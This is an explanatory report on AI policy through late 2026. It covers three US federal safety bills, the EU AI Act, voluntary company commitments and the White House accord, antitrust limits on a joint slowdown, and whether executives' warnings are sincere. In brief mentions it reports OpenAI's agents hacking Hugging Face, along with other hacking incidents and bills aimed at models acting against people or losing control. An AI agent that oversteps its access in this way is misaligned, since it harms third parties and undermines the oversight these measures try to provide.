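China only partly sided with Miliband. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against dividing the world into rival technology groups and recommended open-source models. On 19 November, President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump again rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

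### The three federal bills

By early December, Congress had three detailed proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
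|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan, Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent organisations | A licence before each release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside companies | Possible limits on the speed of AI progress |

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest bill. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, and would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Officials could also require a certain amount of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months.

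The clearest change since June is that Trahan dropped a three-year suspension of state laws on AI development from her revised version of the Obernolte–Trahan bill. Amodei also wanted states to be free to pass stricter rules, but that may not be why she dropped it. Safety advocates and some Democrats had objected to the suspension for months, and Anthropic's own leaked draft bill contained broad limits on state rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Trahan may also have had less need to satisfy Republicans, since Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

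The evidence that executives influenced lawmakers is stronger for the SAFE AI Act's limits on speed. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to tackle pacing and recursive self-improvement directly, and Amodei had made both subjects prominent in September. The draft appeared in the same week as his second essay, but legislators rarely write a bill of this length in a few days, so his September essay is the more likely influence. The bill's sponsors could also have taken the idea from researchers who had worried about self-improving AI for decades.

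### The European Union's law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about 19 months before ChatGPT. The original draft focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring and law enforcement, and said almost nothing about general-purpose models. Members of the European Parliament started to change this in 2022 and 2023. In April 2023, twelve of them wrote that they shared some of the concerns in the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. Two committees approved obligations for the makers of large general-purpose models on 11 May, five days before Altman testified to the Senate and almost three weeks before the extinction statement.

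ChatGPT and a bill already under negotiation therefore shaped the final Act more than these two warnings by executives did. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the new obligations with codes of conduct, but negotiators kept binding rules. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks to society and report serious incidents. The Act lists loss of control among the possible risks, which suggests that debates about catastrophe influenced its content, though scientists had raised the same danger.

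The obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, a date legislators had set in 2024. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in Europe and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When Amodei called for a slowdown six weeks after these powers began, European officials already had a law to apply, while members of Congress were still trying to agree on one.

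### What officials think

The best evidence on how officials' opinions changed is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. Support rose from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans.

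The officials also became much more pessimistic about AI. In 2022, 37 percent expected its overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35 percent expected it to be negative. A year later, 22 percent expected a positive effect and 55 percent a negative one.

The second survey took place at about the time of Altman's testimony and the extinction statement, but it can't isolate their effect because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also come out since the first survey. Hatz and colleagues point to ChatGPT's release as a likely cause of the wider surge in regulation. The harms that officials expected most often were also ordinary ones, with 83 percent expecting more surveillance and 69 percent more misinformation. Local officials don't vote on federal bills, and 57 percent thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

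An experiment with state legislators gives better evidence about cause, but only about what gets their attention. Before ChatGPT's release, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy. They randomly varied whether the email told a story or gave expert information, and measured whether legislators opened it and clicked on the links. Stories worked about as well as expert information, even on a technical subject. This suggests that a vivid warning can get a legislator's attention. But no executive sent the emails, and a legislator who clicks on a link may not vote for a law.

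### Attention, proposals and laws

The warnings most clearly affected politicians' attention to AI. In speeches about what governments should do, von der Leyen, Sunak and Miliband all cited warnings that AI executives had signed or made. In the United States, the number of AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, according to Hatz and colleagues. But ChatGPT could explain most of that increase. In September 2026, Coxon's resignation and the hacking incidents had already alarmed Congress when Amodei's essay appeared.

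The executives' warnings may also have influenced proposals, but their effect is harder to separate from that of other experts, who had similar ideas. The Blumenthal–Hawley outline included licences months after Altman asked for them, and the SAFE AI Act included limits on the speed of progress months after Amodei asked for those. Lawmakers were also free to depart from the executives' versions. Schiff's bill would require a licence even though Altman had told the Senate in 2025 that he opposed approval before release.

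There is little sign that the warnings were decisive for any law. States introduced 191 AI-related bills in 2023 and enacted 14, many of them on specific subjects such as deepfakes, privacy and the police. The two state laws on catastrophic risk came in 2025, and the EU's law came from a process that began in 2021. Executives' warnings may have made all three laws easier to pass, but none depended on a particular speech.

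Members of Congress have now had more warnings than any state legislature. VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks, from Amodei's September essay to the start of December, with "no new laws, no real enforcement". The new Congress will have more members who want to act and better-developed bills to consider. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who says he doesn't mind guardrails but has not said which he would accept.

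## Have the companies restrained themselves?

Without a federal safety law, AI companies in the United States have mostly set their own limits. They have signed several voluntary agreements since 2023, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some of their models. But outsiders can check only some of the companies' promises, and few of these carry a penalty if broken.

### Regulating yourself to avoid a law

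Companies restrain themselves for several reasons, including pressure from customers, employees and courts. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the threat of government regulation as the most obvious pressure. Legislators have less reason to act when an industry seems to police itself.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) turned this idea into an economic model. Companies first decide how much to do voluntarily, and campaigners then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. Companies can foresee that decision, so they may do just enough that a campaign isn't worth the time and money.

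Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and be worth 90 to campaigners, who would have to spend 60 to win it. They would campaign, because they would come out 30 ahead. The company can prevent this by spending 40 on voluntary measures that are worth 40 to the campaigners. A law would then be worth only another 50 to them, less than the 60 they would have to spend, so they would not campaign for it. The company would save 60, and the campaigners would gain 40 instead of 30.

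The result depends on how strong the threat is. If an accident angered the public and cut the cost of a campaign to 45, the campaigners would go ahead despite the voluntary measures. If a campaign had cost more than 90 from the start, the company would have had no need to act. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases in response to a greater threat of regulation, which the researchers measured by growth in conservation group membership.

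The example treats an industry as a single company and assumes that campaigners can see what the voluntary measures achieve. It also assumes that a law is a real possibility. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers agreements in which a government offers companies publicity and modest help for reaching environmental goals. He argues that these may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already ruled out something stronger, in which case the agreement hasn't prevented a law.

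### A chemical industry code and a pause in biology

The chemical industry's best-known voluntary code, Responsible Care, followed the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to join. Members promised to follow principles on pollution, safety and openness with neighbours. For most of the next decade, however, no outsider had to check that they did, and the association did not punish those that fell short.

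Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using government records of toxic releases from more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their sector. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, since a company can benefit from a programme's reputation without doing what the programme requires.

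Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reported in 2013 that members' plants produced about 16 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. They tried to account for which companies join, because dirtier companies may have had harder problems to fix. Their result is compatible with what Maxwell and his co-authors found, because a threat of regulation can make individual companies pollute less even if a shared code adds nothing.

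Molecular biologists restrained themselves more successfully than the AI companies have. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because altered bacteria might spread disease. Researchers appear to have complied. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned their recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from laboratories that ignored them. Congress then considered several bills on the subject but passed none.

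Asilomar therefore restrained researchers and may have helped to prevent a law. It had two advantages that AI companies lack. Most of the scientists depended on the same few public funders, so breaking the rules soon carried a real penalty. Little money was at stake yet, and the full pause lasted only about seven months.

### What AI companies have promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. These included promises to test models for dangers before release, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the learned numbers that someone could copy to steal a model. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* explained at the time that the original commitments were non-binding and applied only to future models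 more powerful than those already available. The White House set up no system to monitor compliance.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum that month, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It is an industry association that publishes technical guidance and helps companies share information about risks, but it doesn't license or punish its members.

Individual companies went further in their safety frameworks, which describe the tests they will run and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within about eight months.

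At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks by February 2025. They would set thresholds above which they considered a risk intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Several missed the deadline. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without the usual safety report, which it published some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and faced no consequence beyond some bad publicity.

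The most serious retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. He may be right, but the same was true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and the promise was valuable mainly because it would apply when it was hard to keep.

By then, California's SB 53 had made part of the system compulsory. Since January 2026, the state has been able to fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. But the law lets a company rewrite its framework, even to weaken it, if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

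### The accord of September 2026

The federal government continued to rely on voluntary measures. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a 30-day review window in which companies could show national security agencies their most cyber-capable models before release. The order gave the government no power to block a model, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

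On 29 September, Trump signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made commitments in 2023, did not sign. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent outside auditor and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The article adds that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before.

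Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he expected the companies to police each other because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". The threat of a damaged reputation can restrain a company that sells to cautious businesses, but it is less reliable when customers can't see what happens inside a laboratory, or when an accident at one company damages confidence in all of them.

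The accord originally had no dates. In October, the administration's new task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December, the companies and the task force agreed on deadlines. By the end of the month, each company is to have an internal team monitoring model safety, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold its first board review by then.

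Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work. It is also unclear what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

That week, several of the same companies signed the Dumfries House Principles, a British initiative that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. The ten principles include keeping humans in control of AI and making models safe and honest "by design". LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

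The table compares the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Main promise | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Test models, protect weights, report risks | Nobody officially | None |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Share information and good practice | Members | None |
| Company safety frameworks, from 2023 | Hold back models that are too dangerous | Mostly the company itself | Fines in California since 2026 |
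| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish frameworks, set limits on risk | Outsiders, from what companies publish | None |
| White House accord, 2026 | Controls, outside auditors, board reviews | Auditors the company hires | None announced |

### Did they keep the 2023 commitments?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of compliance. The team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect threats from insiders. They searched each of the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 76 percent of them, then the whole team settled the rest.

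On average the companies scored 53 percent, and none had a perfect score.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 percent |
| Anthropic | 80 percent |
| Google | 77 percent |
| Microsoft | 73 percent |
| Amazon and Meta | 67 percent each |
| IBM | 53 percent |
| Nvidia and Salesforce | 50 percent each |
| Cohere | 43 percent |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI | 37 percent each |
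| Apple | 13 percent |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of about 17 percent. (The paper gives 22.9 percent in one place, but the companies' individual scores imply the lower figure.) Eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect insider threats. This gap is important because a developer's other safeguards no longer apply once its model is stolen. Companies scored 34 percent on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying rewards.

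By contrast, every company reported what its models could do, though Wang and colleagues point out that this is good marketing anyway. The highest average score, 92 percent for helping people identify AI-generated images and audio, is partly due to the scoring method, which gave full marks to companies with no products that generate images or audio. The eight companies with such products averaged 84 percent.

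The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might protect its model weights well but keep the details secret because publishing them could help a thief. Some low scores also reflect commitments that hardly applied, because several signatories did not mainly develop models. But in most areas companies could have disclosed more without harming themselves, since each security question was answered publicly by at least one company.

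The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models for dangers before July 2023, so they might have scored well without promising anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies, whereas members of Responsible Care did no better than non-members. But the Forum's members are mostly the companies with the most advanced models and the largest safety teams, which may explain their higher scores. To separate the Forum's effect from those advantages, researchers would need scores from before the companies joined, as King and Lenox had for chemical plants.

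Other assessments are also mixed. When *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories about their progress after a year, it found evidence of more testing and watermarking but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI companies on their safety practices. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company received better than a D for its plans to keep superintelligence under control. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but its judges were independent experts.

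Self-governance can also fail while a company is publicly committed to it. On the day of the 2026 accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about the security of its models months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. Executives had asked for faster testing, according to the *Times* account cited in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An outside auditor with access to internal emails might have noticed the problem, which is the best argument for that part of the accord.

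Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, tailored to each kind of company and publicly verifiable. The accord is reasonably well tailored because nearly all its signatories develop frontier models. Its deadlines make it more precise, but each company writes its own minimum standards. Unless the auditors' findings become public, outsiders will have trouble telling whether those standards are demanding or whether anyone meets them.

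### Delays with a visible cost

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related work. VandeHei and Allen report that the company had also delayed some releases.

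Six weeks is a long delay in this industry. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart from each other and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, the delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China if nobody else slowed down.

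The delay is easier to confirm than most safety promises, because a company can't launch a model it hasn't trained. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November. The delay doesn't affect models already on sale, so most of its cost will come later, if competitors win customers with newer ones. Employees may also have pressured the company into it. Just before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

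The decision contrasts with Anthropic's move in February to drop its commitment to pause. It may show that a company can be more careful than its written promises require. It also means the restraint depends on the people in charge, who could resume training early without breaking a rule.

OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the accord. Altman told CNBC that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". A company loses sales and attention when it halts a rollout, though OpenAI could reverse the decision whenever it chose.

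OpenAI's postponement of a planned share sale is harder to count as restraint. Waiting can reduce pressure from new investors to grow quickly, and it delays money that could pay for chips. But companies also postpone share sales because markets are weak or their accounts aren't ready, and a later sale doesn't by itself make any model safer. Anthropic went public in November, shortly before it announced the training delay.

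### Competition and antitrust law

A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, as Musk argued in 2017. Amodei wrote in November that only a law could ensure that every company complies. American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to slow down together.

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to produce less. Amodei's September plan called for common safety standards and limits on progress. Industries often agree on technical standards without breaking the law. A limit on progress is legally riskier for the companies because it would directly delay better products.

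Good intentions might not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings, but the Court held that nobody can defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could reply that they are improving their products' safety rather than avoiding competition, but they would have to persuade a court.

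Since 1961, the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore lobby Congress together to slow the whole industry, though a private agreement to slow it might be illegal.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). To win, the subscribers would have to show that the companies made an agreement, since competitors may independently reach the same opinion. Altman's public support within hours of the essay could look like coordination or just a quick reply. The subscribers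 would also have to show harm, such as paying for worse products than they would otherwise have had.

Even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from talking. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could explain which discussions are legally safe without giving powerful companies general permission to cooperate, though customers could still sue.

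The White House accord largely avoids the antitrust problem because each company adopts its own controls and hires its own auditor. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that one of the task force's leaders is the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. Companies may feel safer discussing standards in front of him. But the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so it doesn't solve the competitive problem that Amodei wanted to address with a joint slowdown.

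### Have voluntary measures replaced laws?

The companies said they would follow the 2023 commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect, and the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* expressed hope that the commitments would lead to binding measures. This partly happened in California, where companies had already been writing safety frameworks for two years when SB 53 required them. Legislators could therefore copy an existing practice, and companies had less reason to call it unworkable. The December 2026 bills in Congress likewise include outside testing and evaluators inside companies, both of which some companies had already accepted voluntarily.

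Vice President Vance presented the voluntary 2026 industry accord as a sign that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). House Speaker Johnson, who had said that the companies could regulate themselves, helped announce it. The text leaves open turning its steps into law "over time", and Zuckerberg told reporters that it was only a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions unanswered.

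This doesn't look much like the model of Maxwell and his colleagues, in which voluntary measures work by satisfying the people who want a law. The accord did not satisfy them. Critics called its language vague, and within ten weeks members of Congress had proposed three bills stricter than anything in it. The companies don't behave like the firm in the model either, because Amodei kept asking for a law after he signed.

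Lyon's account of weak agreements fits better. Trump opposed binding federal rules both before and after the accord, and Congress was already deadlocked. The accord gave him something to offer a worried public, but a law was unlikely that autumn with or without it. If the accord has held back legislation at all, it has probably done so by giving reluctant lawmakers such as Johnson a better excuse not to act.

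That excuse could matter more in 2027, when Democrats control Congress and a law is more likely. If the auditors find serious problems and publish them, they will strengthen the case for binding rules. But opponents of a law will be able to argue that the problem is already under control if companies meet every deadline with standards that outsiders can't examine.

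## Are the warnings sincere or self-serving?

Amodei kept asking for a law after he signed the White House accord. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, says the law would protect large AI companies from smaller competitors. Other critics think executives warn of catastrophe to avoid regulation of the harms AI already causes. The executives may also believe their own warnings. Nobody can observe their motives directly, but their companies' requests to lawmakers are better evidence than their speeches.

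### The case for self-interest

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Stigler thought industries get their way because a protective rule is worth a lot to a few companies, while each customer loses too little to fight it.

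In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained why such rules often have moral support too. His example was laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for a day. Politicians can defend the laws with the Baptists' reasons, and the two groups don't have to coordinate. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI, casting safety campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives as the bootleggers. An executive can also be both, fearing a catastrophe and still profiting from the rules that this fear produces.

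Sacks explains how Amodei's November proposals might help the largest companies. In a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen, he wrote, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," but he thought the proposals would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. If audits and reports cost every developer $20 million a year, for example, they would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion and 40 percent at one that earns $50 million.

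This argument depends on the assumption that small companies would have to pay. California's SB 53 requires only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Amodei's proposals also concern frontier models, which few companies can afford to train. Fixed costs could still discourage a company from crossing the threshold, and lawmakers could later lower the threshold. Some safety advocates want to cover smaller models, because people can download and modify them, and Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a law that did so. Sacks also has his own interests, as a technology investor and a long-standing opponent of Anthropic. In 2025 he accused the company of using Democratic states to "backdoor Woke AI".

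Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in 1953 and decided to answer evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. He thinks talk of extinction causes the same delay. He notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed one. He doubts the AI executives agreed on this strategy in secret, and thinks they probably just noticed that the story worked.

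Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint in September 2026. She said that talk of existential risk pushes aside present dangers, such as military AI systems that already help to kill people. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), an Associated Press story, also quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook. Rolfes thought the companies wanted to impress investors before their share offerings. He said they could build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors by presenting themselves as the safest investment.

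*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists ways that talk of existential risk can benefit AI companies. Such talk makes their products seem powerful, attracts employees and investors, and gives executives influence over policy. It may also lead to burdensome rules that hold back competitors, and it may let companies call for regulation while ordinary products go unregulated.

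Warnings about AI could help a company keep competitors out or distract lawmakers, but these aims require opposite lobbying. A company that wants to keep competitors out should push for strict licences, while one that wants to distract lawmakers should resist binding rules. Critics often accuse companies of both, but a company's lobbying can be evidence for one accusation and against the other.

### The case for sincerity

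Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, when he had no AI company to promote. This is good evidence that he believed it then, but weaker evidence of what he believes now. By November 2023 he was saying, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct."

In December 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. The journalist Garrison Lovely found in his Obsolete essay that Musk was the only current leader of a large technology company who had explicitly said that AI could cause human extinction. Andy Jassy of Amazon told shareholders that the benefits of AI would "astound us all" and didn't mention extinction. If warnings of extinction were good for business, we might expect more of these executives to give them.

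One objection is that the companies have different interests. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone and would lose from limits on computing power, while Meta gave its models away and would have lost from rules against that. Fear of AI is more useful to a company that sells access to a closed model and calls itself careful. But Google also sells access to a closed model, and Pichai mostly talked about deepfakes.

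Lovely also asked an employee at one of the leading AI companies whether its founders took the danger seriously. The employee had discussed it with "basically everyone relevant" and thought the concern was usually genuine. The employee is anonymous and hardly neutral, but had heard what executives say in private.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into four claims about extinction talk: that it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. For each claim, the paper examines whether the effect exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

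Swoboda and his co-authors find little evidence for most of the claims that the warnings are self-serving. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than warnings of extinction. Executives have long dominated policy debates in many industries, including tobacco and energy, where they usually minimised the risks. Kayser-Bril mentions the same history, but he treats AI executives' emphasis on risk as a new kind of trick. Swoboda and his co-authors think such a trick would be risky, because frightened voters and politicians are likely to want more regulation of AI now.

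In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers sent a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleging that the company's employment agreements discouraged staff from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to spread alarm would have little reason to silence its employees. But the complaint also makes it harder to believe that OpenAI badly wanted officials to understand the danger.

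Swoboda and colleagues accept that talk of extinction could distract somewhat from present harms, since removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent a loss of control. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The paper is mainly about the effects of extinction talk, so it is only indirect evidence about executives' motives.

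Independent scientists such as Bengio share the executives' concern, which makes the executives' sincerity more plausible because it shows that well-informed people can reach the same conclusion without owning an AI company. It doesn't prove that a particular executive is sincere, since someone who cared only about profit could repeat a scientist's warning, and the warning could still be correct.

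### What the companies asked lawmakers for

In June 2023, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 to lighten the AI Act. OpenAI had told officials that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, even though customers could use it for risky purposes. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose models. In July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign the EU's voluntary code for complying with the Act. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

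California's SB 1047 was a harder test of sincerity because it would have applied to the companies at home. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, which was consistent with Altman's 2023 request for federal licences. That explanation became less convincing in May 2025, when Altman told the Senate that he also opposed requiring federal approval.

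Anthropic first asked California's legislators to weaken the bill by dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, although xAI would have had to comply with it.

Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree about why it asked for these changes. A critic whose account appears in *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that Anthropic systematically tried to weaken or kill strong rules in Europe, California and New York. According to 凤凰网, Amodei said in December 2026 that the company had been pragmatic and had sought the strictest rules that were politically realistic. He complained that both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates had criticised this approach. An amendment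 that weakens a bill may also help it pass, so the amendments alone can't show which account is right.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. In New York, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised an early version of the RAISE Act, partly because he thought its fines could endanger smaller companies. Sacks later used a similar argument against Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final version of the RAISE Act.

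Anthropic gave up fairly little by supporting these laws, since it had been publishing its own safety framework since 2023. But much of Silicon Valley fought the laws, according to WIRED, and Anthropic has since gone further. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, said in 2026 that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems.

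The companies have divided most clearly over whether the federal government should override state AI laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That June, the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year ban on state AI rules. Anthropic opposed the ban, which the Senate soon rejected.

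Anthropic's position looked less firm after its draft federal bill leaked in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law at all because it would have displaced state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the company had only turned its published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices. He said some ideas from Amodei's September essay were too new to include. Mowshowitz answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it wants.

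The table compares the companies' public positions with what they sought.

| Company | Public position | What it sought from lawmakers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences for the most advanced models, 2023 | Lighter EU duties, defeat of SB 1047, relief from state laws |
| Anthropic | Safety tests before release, 2023 | A weaker SB 1047, then SB 53; broad limits on state laws in its 2026 draft |
| Google | Proportionate rules, 2020; extinction warning signed by Hassabis, 2023 | Lighter EU duties, defeat of SB 1047, a ban on state AI rules |
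| Meta | "Doomsday scenarios" are irresponsible, 2017 | Defeat of SB 1047, a ban on state AI rules |
| xAI | AI threatens civilisation (Musk, 2017) | Passage of SB 1047 |

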